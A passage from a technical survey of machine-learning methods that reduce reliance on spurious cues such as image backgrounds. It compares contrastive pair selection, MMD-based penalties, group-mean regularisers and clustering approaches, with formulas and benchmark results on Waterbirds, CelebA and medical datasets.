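These results are the best evidence that the choice of pairs causes the improvement, since the loss and the network are the same in every row. Choosing better positives adds 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA over pairs chosen by class alone. Choosing the negatives by cue as well adds another 6 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA.

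Pairing samples by class alone gains nothing over ordinary training on Waterbirds, but it helps on CelebA (61.5% against 47.7% for ordinary training). This is probably because CelebA's non-blond faces are split almost evenly between men and women, so about half of the random pairs within that class differ in gender. Only the blond class is severely imbalanced. Choosing pairs deliberately can therefore add more when useful pairs rarely arise by chance.

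### The alignment loss and the worst-group gap

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains through the *alignment loss*, the average distance between representations of same-class samples that differ in the cue. For two groups $g$ and $g'$ of one class, with training images $G$ and $G'$, it is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(g,g')=\frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|}\sum_{x\in G}\sum_{x'\in G'}\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2$$

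For a class with more than two groups, they take the largest value over all pairs of groups. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every class y satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)\;\le\; B\,C_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)\;+\;\max_{g}\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

The left side is the gap between the expected loss on the worst group of the class and the expected loss on the whole class. On the right, B limits the size of the final layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with that layer's output, and $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take. $|\mathcal{G}_y|$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group g.

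The proof has three steps:

1. If two images of one class have representations a distance d apart, their losses differ by at most $B\,C_1\,d$. Averaged over all pairs from two groups, this limits the difference between the groups' average training losses.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample strays from the true mean, extends the result from the training images to the whole population. This step adds the square-root term.
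3. The loss on the whole class is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so the worst group cannot exceed that average by more than the largest difference between two groups.

The square-root term is large for small groups. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, and its class has two groups. With δ = 0.05 the term is

$$C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log 40}{56}}\approx 0.73\,C_2$$

The gap for that group cannot exceed 0.95 $C_2$ anyway, because the group makes up 5% of the class average, so even perfect alignment would rule out only the most extreme gaps. The smallest group would need about 2,950 images to bring the term down to 0.1 $C_2$. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the term is 0.15 $C_2$, which is more useful. The constants are also looser than necessary, since an earlier line of the proof adds separate terms for the two groups, which total about 0.45 $C_2$ for waterbirds.

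A more basic problem with applying the theorem to a trained network is that Hoeffding's inequality assumes the model does not depend on the sample, but the network has trained on those same 56 images. If it memorised them, the alignment loss on the training set could be zero with no benefit for new birds. The argument is sound for alignment loss measured on held-out images, and Zhang and colleagues do use test images for the alignment figures in their experiments.

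Those figures support the theory only in part. Across the four choices of pairs on Waterbirds, alignment loss ranges from 0.60 for Correct-N-Contrast to 0.69 for class-only pairs, a 13% difference that accompanies a 26-point difference in worst-group accuracy. It also puts the two middle rows of the table in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues measured a second quantity, the mutual information between the representation and the background, which estimates how much the representation reveals about the background. This ranks all four correctly:

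| Choice of pairs (Waterbirds) | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 0.602 | 0.002 |
| Negatives by cue only | 86.1% | 0.667 | 0.016 |
| Negatives by class only | 82.2% | 0.622 | 0.160 |
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3% | 0.693 | 0.484 |

On CelebA, both measures get the middle two the wrong way round.

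A further experiment used the same anchors and positives but minimised the alignment loss directly, with no negatives. Alignment loss on Waterbirds fell to 0.216, about a third of its value under the contrastive loss, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 88.5% to 82.3%. (The paper's table lists 82.3% as the average and 88.9% as the worst-group accuracy, but an average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy, and the paper's text fits the reverse reading.) The representation also contained far more information about the background, with an estimate of 0.327. To weaken the cue, the network apparently has to separate the lake mallard from the sparrow on the sea as well as bring the forest mallard closer to the lake mallard.

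### Choosing pairs by the similarities of a frozen model

Correct-N-Contrast trains two full networks, which takes a lot of compute for large pretrained models. Zhang and Ré (2022) adapt the idea to such models in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*. They leave a model such as CLIP unchanged and train only an *adapter*, a two-layer network that takes CLIP's representations as input. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the dataset, by comparing an image with phrases such as "photo of a waterbird". These predictions replace the first of the two networks.

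The anchors are images that CLIP misclassifies in this way, and the positives are images of the same class that it classifies correctly. The negatives are the images of other classes nearest to the anchor in CLIP's representation. A second loss term draws each image towards the phrase for its class.

With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.6% zero-shot, 60.8% with an adapter trained in the ordinary way and 83.7% with a contrastive adapter. On CelebA, the ordinary adapter lowered it from 74.0% to 36.1%, while the contrastive adapter raised it to 90.0%. Zhang and Ré also tested Living-17, which has no strong spurious cue because each class combines several kinds of animal in nearly equal numbers. There, the ordinary adapter did better than the contrastive one (70.7% against 62.0%). The contrastive term seems worth adding when exceptions to a cue are rare,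 but it can lower accuracy otherwise.

The nearest images of another class should make good negatives because most of them share a spurious cue with the image they are compared to. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested this on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which the background and a second object in the scene both predict the class. In a frozen encoder's representation, two images with the same class and background had an average similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584, so the background affected similarity almost as much as the class did. Sharing a cue was also much more common among similar images of different classes. Of the 986 most similar pairs of training images from different classes, 94.8% shared at least one of the two cues, compared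 with 18.1% of all 16 million such pairs.

Mertia and colleagues train a single linear map on top of the frozen representation. The training pushes apart different-class pairs whose similarity is high and pulls together same-class pairs whose similarity is low. Each pair stops contributing once its similarity reaches a set margin. The method doesn't require training an initial model or guessing the cue. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 81.2%, compared with 38.7% for a linear classifier on the unchanged representation and 61.3% for the best competing method. The approach depends on the cue having enough weight in the encoder's representation to affect the similarities. A small cue, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, might not have enough.

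### Giving the most informative pairs more weight

In SpurCon, Nadir and colleagues keep all same-class pairs and weight each pair by how much the model should learn from it. They divide an anchor's positives into three sets. In the table, "identity" means the patient for medical images and the species for Waterbirds.

| Set | Identity | Inferred cue | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Different | 4 |
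| 2 | Same | Same | 2 |
| 3 | Different | Either | 1 |

The loss for one anchor is then

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\sum_{k=1}^{3}-\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where $P_k(i)$ is the k-th set and $\alpha_k$ its weight. Because the formula averages within each set, the weights apply to whole sets, and single pairs can differ by much more than 4 to 1. Suppose an anchor has one positive in the first set, three in the second and 100 in the third. A pair in the first set then has a weight of 4, a pair in the second 0.67 and a pair in the third 0.01. Two scans of one patient, with and without a chest tube, can count as much as 400 scans of other patients. Unlike Correct-N-Contrast, SpurCon does not choose its negatives by cue, and every image of another class in the batch serves as one.

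Nadir and colleagues used the true cue labels to test the weights on generated images with one or two holes. The cue was a striped or dotted background, and the identity was colour. The standard supervised contrastive loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.2%, and three equal weights gave 60.3%. Increasing the weight of the first set alone, the pairs that differ only in the cue, raised this accuracy to 78.5%. The full ordering reached 80.7%, but the extra 2.2 points are within the variation between runs, so almost all of the gain comes from the first set.

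The results below are worst-group accuracy on real data, in per cent. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP pretrained on biomedical images and text.

| Method | Image network | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | CLIP; BiomedCLIP for medical images | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| The same, with rare groups weighted up | CLIP; BiomedCLIP for medical images | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
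| Just Train Twice | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
| Contrastive Adapters | CLIP | 77.7 | 50.8 | 24.6 |
| SpurCon | CLIP; BiomedCLIP for medical images | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

SpurCon ranks first in each column, but three of the competing methods used a different network. Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs. For X-rays and skin lesions, Contrastive Adapters used CLIP, while SpurCon used an encoder built for medical images. SpurCon's wide margins over these methods on the medical datasets may come as much from the encoder as from the loss.

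The fairest comparison is with the reweighted logistic regression, which uses the same representations. SpurCon beats it by 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CheXpert and 6.4 on ISIC. On CheXpert, giving more weight to the rare groups accounts for 35 of the 37 points gained over plain logistic regression, and contrastive training adds the other two. The lead is clearest on Waterbirds, though SpurCon had the species of each training bird there. Zhang and Ré reported 86.9% on Waterbirds for their own method with a larger version of CLIP, nine points above that method's score in this table and almost level with SpurCon.

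Same-patient pairs may also contribute little on the medical datasets. For Waterbirds, Nadir and colleagues fill each batch with images that share an identity, so the first two sets are seldom empty. For CheXpert and ISIC, they balance the batch across groups, so two images of one patient share a batch only by chance. On the ISIC validation data, raising the first weight from 4 to 50,000 changed worst-group accuracy from 67.5% to 67.7%. They interpret this as insensitivity to the exact weights, but it might equally mean that few batches contain a pair from the first set.

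### Using the contrastive loss to prune a network

The methods above use the contrastive loss to adjust weights. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le and colleagues use it to decide which weights of a finished network to keep. Their method, PruSC, assumes that an ordinarily trained network already contains a smaller network that relies on core features. They freeze all the weights and give each one a trainable score $\pi_i$ for whether it stays. The training objective is

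$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\sum_i \pi_i + \beta\,L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The first term preserves accuracy, and the second favours removing connections. The third is the supervised contrastive loss, which takes positives from other clusters and negatives from the anchor's own cluster. After removing about half the weights, the method fine-tunes the rest for a few passes on a class-balanced tenth of the training data, using only the classification loss.

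PruSC raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 49.7% to 89.7%, with no cue labels even for validation. On Waterbirds it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.5%. Zhang and colleagues found a much lower starting point of 62.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, so gains should be compared only within one paper. PruSC's published comparison with Correct-N-Contrast mistakenly uses the Group DRO figures from the Correct-N-Contrast paper. The correct worst-group figures for Correct-N-Contrast are 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, so PruSC is about level with it on CelebA and six points behind on Waterbirds, though Correct-N-Contrast had cue labels for the validation set.

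Le and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one by one, on CelebA with a smaller network:

| Pruning | Fine-tuning on the balanced subset | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With contrastive loss | Classification loss | 89.6% |
| With contrastive loss | None | 43.7% |
| Without contrastive loss | Classification loss | 41.8% |
| With contrastive loss | Classification and contrastive loss | 67.7% |
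| None | Classification loss | 78.9% |

The 48-point gap between the first and third rows overstates the benefit of the contrastive loss, because pruning without that loss does much worse than not pruning at all. Fine-tuning the whole network on the balanced subset is much simpler and already gives 78.9%, about 11 points less than contrastive pruning. Oddly, the fourth row shows that using the same loss during fine-tuning lowers the result by 22 points. Le and colleagues suggest that pruning has already arranged the representation, and that training it again on a small subset distorts it.

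They also found that worst-group accuracy was lower when negatives were only images of other classes from the anchor's cluster than when they could be images of any class. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite on the same dataset, where using negatives of any class lowered accuracy by 14 points. The results probably differ because PruSC's clusters are so uniform in hair colour that they contain very few images of another class.

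Pairs from different clusters can differ in several cues at once, so Le and colleagues checked six attributes in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.3% to 89.6% for faces grouped by beard, and from 48.5% to 88.9% for faces grouped by gender. They describe an improvement for every attribute, but in their results it fell from 88.2% to 82.0% for faces grouped by age. The rarest age group improved slightly, so the drop was in another group that had been doing well.

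## How can whole groups or clusters of samples be compared instead of pairs?

Two waterbirds on different backgrounds usually differ in other ways too, such as species, and a penalty on the distance between their representations also penalizes those differences. Suppose a network represents each waterbird by its background (+1 for water, −1 for land) and its species (+1 for duck, −1 for gull), and both species are equally common on both backgrounds. The squared distance between a waterbird on water and one on land is then 6 on average: 4 for the background and 2 for the species. The squared distance between the average waterbird on water and the average waterbird on land is only 4, because the species values average to zero in each group. Comparing whole sets can therefore isolate the cue better than comparing pairs, provided the sets are large enough for other differences to average out.

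### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between two sets, A and B, computed from the similarities of their members:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\underset{a,a'\in A}{\mathrm{avg}}\,k(a,a')+\underset{b,b'\in B}{\mathrm{avg}}\,k(b,b')-2\,\underset{a\in A,\,b\in B}{\mathrm{avg}}\,k(a,b)$$

Here k is a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two representations are. If images on water are as similar to images on land as they are to one another, and vice versa, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

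With the dot product as kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the two means, so it is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ. For example, the sets {−1, 1} and {0, 0} both average zero, so their linear MMD is zero. The radial basis kernel, $\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\gamma^2)$, distinguishes them. With γ = 1, the average kernel value is 0.57 within the first set, 1 within the second and 0.61 between the two, which gives an MMD² of 0.35. With the radial basis kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

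### Why a simple comparison of backgrounds fails

Penalising the MMD between the representations of all images on water and all images on land discourages a network from learning to recognise birds. Most images on water show waterbirds, so a network that recognises birds will represent the two sets differently.

Suppose half the images show waterbirds, labelled +1, and half show landbirds, labelled −1. The background matches the bird in 95% of images. A perfect core feature equals the label, so it averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on water backgrounds and −0.9 on land backgrounds. The linear penalty is the square of the difference between these averages, 1.8² = 3.24. The penalty for a feature that encodes only the background is not much higher, at 4.

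A network can avoid the linear penalty by computing "bird minus 0.9 times background", which has the same average on both backgrounds. The result is 1.9 for a waterbird on land but only 0.1 for a typical waterbird on water, so a little noise would cause errors on most of the data. The radial basis kernel prevents this, but its penalty conflicts with accuracy even more directly. If the network's predictions are independent of the background, it must predict "waterbird" equally often on water and on land. Waterbirds actually make up 95% of the birds on water and 5% of those on land, so the network's error rates on the two backgrounds add up to at least 90%, and its in-distribution accuracy can't exceed 55%.

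Comparing groups within a class removes the problem. The core feature is the same for every waterbird, so its average doesn't depend on the background and its penalty is zero. The background feature still gets a penalty of 4.

### Reweighting the data first

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, keep the comparison between backgrounds but first reweight the data so that class and background are unrelated. An image of class y with cue value v gets the weight

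$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

In the standard Waterbirds training set, this weight is 14.7 for a waterbird on land, 5.2 for a landbird on water, 0.78 for a landbird on land and 0.27 for a waterbird on water, so a waterbird on land counts 54 times as much as one on water. In the 95% example, the core feature now averages zero on both backgrounds, so its penalty falls from 3.24 to zero.

The training objective applies the weights to both parts:

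$$\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_u(\text{cue}=0,\ \text{cue}=1)$$

In principle the weighted classification loss would be enough, because with unlimited data the best classifier for the reweighted distribution ignores the background. With limited data, a few heavily weighted images make training noisy, and the MMD term is meant to reduce that noise. Makar and colleagues prove for linear models that if the MMD is at most τ, the component of the model's coefficient vector along the average difference between backgrounds is at most τ divided by the size of that difference. The penalty therefore constrains the model more when the backgrounds differ more.

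They also prove that if the weighted MMD is at most τ, the expected loss on any test set with the same class proportions but a different mix of backgrounds exceeds the loss on the reweighted distribution by less than 2τ. One condition is that the label can be computed from the representation. A feature equal to the product of bird and background, each coded ±1, fails this condition. With balanced classes and backgrounds, it is independent of the background after reweighting, but within each class it reveals the background completely.

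The experiments used a cleaner version of Waterbirds, with gulls and warblers on hand-picked backgrounds. Bird type matched background in 90% of training images. Averaged over 20 simulations, the weighted MMD method ranked test images best, and its lead grew as the mix of birds and backgrounds in the test set moved further from the training mix. Most of the gain came from using the weights during training. An unweighted penalty gave fairly stable but poor results, as expected from the 55% limit. The weighted penalty kept most of its advantage on the original backgrounds, some of which show very little water.

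A second experiment used CheXpert X-rays to detect pneumonia, with the patient's sex as the cue. In training, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on test data with and without this link between sex and pneumonia.

| Method | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| The same, with reweighted data | 0.86 | 0.69 |
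| Unweighted MMD | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD within each class | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weighted MMD | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Reweighting alone accounts for 7 of the 13 points gained on data without the link. The MMD term adds the other 6 and barely lowers the score on familiar data. The first row is strange because ordinary training should do well when the shortcut still works, but it scored 15 points less there than the reweighted version. Its standard error over five runs was more than 6 points, so the second row is a safer baseline.

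A network can also overfit the penalty, so that the MMD is small on training images but not on new ones. To guard against this, Makar and colleagues discard every candidate model whose MMD on validation data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. This test is weaker when the validation set is small, because the MMD estimate is noisy and a model that still uses the cue can pass.

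### Comparing groups within each class

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, compare backgrounds within each class, so they need no weights. They prove that if a model's output is independent of the cue given the class, its expected loss stays the same however the mix of cue and class changes. This assumes class proportions stay fixed and the data within each group have the same distribution in training and testing.

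Their penalty compares losses instead of representations. For each class they take the largest difference in average loss between two cue values, then average over classes:

$$\mathrm{CSV}(f)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\max_{z,z'}\big(L_{y,z}-L_{y,z'}\big)$$

CSV stands for *conditional spurious variation*, and $L_{y,z}$ is the average loss on samples of class y with cue value z. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rule that uses only the background has a CSV of 1, because in each class it gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong.

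The theorem by Zhang and colleagues bounds the difference between groups' losses by the distance between their representations. Yi and colleagues penalise the difference in losses directly, using a measure called CSV. They prove that the gap between the training loss and the loss on any new mix of groups is at most CSV plus the usual in-distribution generalisation gap. But the training estimate of CSV is useless once a network has memorised the minority examples. Every group's training loss is then near zero, so the penalty is too, even if the network does badly on new minority examples such as waterbirds in forests.

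The error bound for the estimate allows for this, but it can be very loose. When one group is very rare, the bound shrinks with the square root of that group's size, but a hidden factor in it grows with the square root of the number of model parameters. For a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, that factor is about 5,000, while the square root of the group size is only 7.5 for the 56 waterbirds on land. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for that group.

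The penalty normally requires a cue label for every sample and at least one sample in every group. When there are no cue labels, Yi and colleagues minimise an estimated upper bound on CSV instead. They report consistent improvements on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

### Group means and the classifier's weights

A representation can contain the background without the final layer using it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, therefore penalise differences between group means only as far as they line up with the final layer's weights. Their method, SCER, estimates two directions from the group means:

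- The *spurious direction*, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, is the average difference between groups of the same class with different cues, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
- The *core direction*, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, is the average difference between groups of different classes with the same cue, such as waterbirds and landbirds on land.

The penalty for the spurious direction simplifies to

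$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\beta_j^{\top}\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta_j^{\top}\Sigma\,\beta_j}}$$

where m is the number of classes, $\beta_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class j, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$ has the same form with the core direction. The total loss is the Group DRO loss plus $\lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}$ minus $\lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$, so training weakens the response to the cue and strengthens the response to the class.

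The justification is a formula for a simple case with two classes and two cue values. Each group has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance, and the minority groups are almost absent from training. If S and C measure how strongly the classifier responds to the spurious and core directions, the error on the worst group is normally

$$\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}S-\tfrac{1}{2}C\big)$$

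where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With C = 4, reducing S from 2 to 1 lowers the error from 15.9% to 6.7%, and removing the spurious response altogether lowers it to 2.3%.

The training loss follows this formula only loosely. The formula has one weight vector, while the loss averages over one vector per class. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores by the same amount, which changes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}$ but no predictions. Training could therefore lower the penalty without making the classifier less reliant on the background. The loss also takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences, which discards the signs that the formula needs. Support for SCER therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

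The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Best rival" is the best competing method in the main comparison, where every method except ordinary training uses cue labels during training. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. This version of ColorMNIST has two classes, and a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that recognises every digit would score about 75%.

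| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best rival | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| ColorMNIST, 80% match | 30.9 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.8 |

SCER leads its best rival by at most 1.1 points. Its reported gain over Group DRO on Waterbirds is 12.6 points, but Zhang and colleagues got 89.9% from Group DRO on that dataset, which would reduce the gain to 1.3 points. Last-layer retraining reached 91.0% in SCER's appendix, effectively tying with SCER.

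SCER's advantage over other methods is larger when exceptions to the match between colour and label are very rare. On ColorMNIST with a 99% match, it scored 56.0%, compared with 47.5% for the next-best method and 38.7% for Group DRO. When Park and colleagues removed one of the four groups from training, SCER scored 59.6% and Group DRO scored 44.1%. The other class still had both colours, which probably gave SCER enough information to estimate the spurious direction. Both penalty terms seem to help. At a 95% match, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either one alone and 72.8% with both.

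SCER can also use inferred cues. On ColorMNIST, an existing inference method produced groups that matched the true ones more than 95% of the time. With these groups, SCER's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for Group DRO. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points, so this result is only suggestive.

### Clusters that act as shortcuts

*SCISSOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) requires neither cue labels nor a named cue. It is based on the observation that a topic can be a shortcut. If all the food reviews in a training set are positive, a sentiment classifier may learn that anything about food is positive, and then misread a complaint about ice cream as praise.

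The method has four steps:

1. Pass every training sample through a frozen pretrained model and compute the cosine similarity between every two representations.
2. Turn the similarities into probabilities of moving from one sample to another, and find clusters with the Markov clustering algorithm. This alternately simulates longer random walks, which spread out within dense regions, and strengthens the likeliest moves, until the samples separate into blocks.
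3. Select the clusters in which one label dominates, and train a small extra network layer to rearrange their representations. Repeat the clustering as the representations change, until they no longer show a tendency to cluster.
4. Freeze that layer and train a classifier on its output.

Training in the third step uses sets of four samples. If the anchor is a complaint about soup, the positive is a complaint from another cluster, perhaps about a sofa. The "intermediate" is another complaint about food, and the negative is a favourable review. The loss for any three of them is

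$$\max\big(0,\ d(a,p)-d(a,n)+0.2\big)$$

where d is cosine distance, and a, p and n serve as anchor, positive and negative in that comparison. Three of the four possible triplets separate complaints from praise. The remaining one asks for the sofa complaint to be closer to the soup complaint than the other food complaint is.

This last triplet is closely related to MMD. If we draw anchors equally from two clusters of complaints and ignore the cut-off at zero, the average loss is 0.2 plus half the squared distance between the clusters' mean representations. That squared distance is their linear MMD². The network can't meet the 0.2 margin on average, so it minimizes this loss by making the two means equal.

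Yang and colleagues tested SCISSOR on GYAFC (formal or informal sentences), Yelp reviews, chest X-rays (pneumonia or healthy) and Not-MNIST (images of letters). They trained on clusters with unbalanced labels and tested on clusters from the same dataset with balanced labels. On GYAFC, BERT, a pretrained language model, scored about 20 points lower on these test clusters than on familiar ones, but only 3 points lower when trained on balanced clusters. This is good evidence that the imbalance, rather than harder test clusters, causes most of the drop.

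The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three pretrained models tested on each dataset. The plain triplet loss uses only the class labels.

| Dataset | No correction | Plain triplet loss | SCISSOR with k-means | SCISSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYAFC | 77.8 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Yelp | 84.0 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 75.3 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Not-MNIST | 89.0 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 |

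Over all twelve combinations of model and dataset, SCISSOR gains 5.0 points and the plain triplet loss gains 3.9. Clustering therefore adds about one point to the triplet loss, or 0.3 points when k-means replaces Markov clustering. The published tables don't include the variation between runs, so it is hard to tell whether either difference is real. The gains also depend on the pretrained model. RoBERTa gained 12 points on Yelp, while the stronger LLaMA 3.2 gained 0.2.

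The test also favours the method, because the training and test data differ by a shift between clusters of the kind SCISSOR looks for. None of the four datasets has a known spurious cue, such as a background or a ruler. Yang and colleagues interpret the clusters as topics, citing their agreement with a topic model, but the published agreement scores go as high as 2.44 on a scale with a maximum of 1. If the scores are percentages, the clusters are almost unrelated to the topics. As with other clustering methods, a cluster could also reflect a core feature, such as anger in negative reviews.

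*Impact of Dissimilarity Loss on Out of Distribution Generalization* (Cazacu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, takes the simpler approach of pushing apart samples that share a cue. It penalises the average cosine similarity between samples with the same label and the same background. The idea is that two handwritten sevens on the same photograph can only get different representations if the network encodes something besides the photograph. The loss helped a small network when each digit had a moderate number of backgrounds. It lowered accuracy with more than about 32 backgrounds per digit, because they were then too varied to be a useful shortcut. Some runs collapsed to near-random accuracy, and this happened more often as the penalty's weight increased.

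### Energy differences among training samples

Chen, Wu and Yan (2025), in *Regularizing Energy among Training Samples for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare samples by a single number. The *energy* of a sample comes from the scores $f_y(x)$ that the classifier gives each class y before turning them into probabilities:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{y}\exp f_y(x)$$

Low energy roughly means that a sample resembles the model's training data. Energy is separate from the prediction, since scores of (4, 0) and (1, −3) give identical class probabilities but energies of −4.02 and −1.02. Models tend to assign lower energy to kinds of sample that were common in training. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, the correlation between class size and average energy was −0.74 under ordinary training and −0.26 under an older method that enforces wider margins for rare classes.

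Energy regularisation, which adds a term $b_x E(x)$ to the cross-entropy loss, combines two established remedies for rare classes, reweighting samples and adjusting their margins. Chen and colleagues show from the gradient that the term multiplies the sample's weight by $1-b_x$ and changes the target probability of the correct class from 1 to $1/(1-b_x)$. With $b_x=0.2$, the sample counts 0.8 times as much and the target is 1.25. No probability can reach 1.25, so training keeps raising the correct class's score, which widens the margin. A negative $b_x$ gives the sample more weight and a smaller margin.

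For rare classes, the class sizes show which samples need help. For an unlabelled cue nothing so simple is available, so the method estimates how a small energy penalty on each training sample would change the loss on a set of validation samples:

$$I(x)=-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla E(x)$$

The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If I(x) is positive, lowering the sample's energy would raise the validation loss, so the method raises the energy. If I(x) is negative, the method lowers the energy. It then fine-tunes the model with these penalties.

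The energy depends on only one sample, so the relation between samples enters through I(x), which compares the gradients of training and validation samples. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Chen and colleagues take the validation samples from the training set to avoid using extra data, but if 95% of those samples have the usual background, reducing their average loss can favour the shortcut. The method therefore doesn't need a cue label for each sample, but it needs validation samples on which the shortcut works less well, for instance from a different training domain.

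### What each method needs to know about the cue

| Method | What it compares | Information about the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Makar and colleagues | Reweighted sets with different cue values | A label for every training sample |
| Yi and colleagues | Average losses of groups within a class | A label for every training sample, or none if it uses the upper bound |
| Park and colleagues | Group means, relative to the final layer's weights | A true or inferred label for every training sample |
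| Yang and colleagues | Clusters of pretrained representations | None, but the cue must show up as clusters with unbalanced labels |
| Cazacu | Samples that share a class and a cue | A label for every training sample in the main version |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradients of training and validation samples | No labels, but suitable validation samples |

The group methods are harder to use when there are several cues or when a cue has many values. Makar and colleagues designed their penalty for one cue with two values. For more values, they suggest adding an MMD term for every pair, which would take 45 terms for a cue with ten values. SCISSOR avoids that problem but compares every sample with every other. For the 220,000 sentences in GYAFC, the full table of similarities would have 48 billion entries, so large datasets require an approximation that keeps only near neighbours.

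### Small groups and small batches

Networks train on small batches, which may contain few or no samples from the smallest group. SCER's default batch for images has 108 samples. Drawn at random from Waterbirds, it would contain 1.3 waterbirds on land on average, and 28% of batches would contain none. The "group mean" is then often the representation of a single bird, so it still reflects that bird's species and pose, which averaging was supposed to remove. The batch is also too small to estimate the full covariance matrix Σ, because a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 dimensions and 108 images can vary along at most 107 independent directions.

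MMD also has a bias in small samples. If two sets of sizes m and n come from exactly the same distribution, the expected value of the formula given earlier, with the radial basis kernel, is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\Big)(1-\kappa)$$

where κ is the average similarity between two independent samples. Two sets of 54 give 0.04(1 − κ). One waterbird on land and 24 on water give 1.04(1 − κ), about 28 times as much, even for a network that ignores backgrounds completely. That part of the penalty pushes the network to make all waterbirds alike.

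Comparing within classes is therefore sound in theory but noisy in practice. Makar and colleagues give an example where one class makes up 10% of the data, so a batch of 16 has only about two samples from that class to divide between the cue values. In their Waterbirds experiments, the weighted comparison was far more accurate than the within-class comparison at that batch size, and the within-class results varied more at every batch size.

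Weighting partly solves the problem. It compares all images on land with all images on water, which makes both sets larger, but a few images receive much of the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 3,554 weighted land images in Waterbirds are equivalent to about 880 equally weighted ones, and the 1,241 water images to about 310.

Estimates can also be carried over between batches. Yi and colleagues' algorithm blends each new estimate into a running average, which smooths out the effect of batches with few or no minority examples. Another option is to fill each batch equally from all groups. On Waterbirds, a quarter of every 108-image batch would then be waterbirds on land, and each of the 56 training images in that group would appear about 21 times per 4,795 training samples. The estimates would be steadier, but the network would also have more chances to memorise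 those 56 images.

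## What can a model learn from two samples that differ in one respect?

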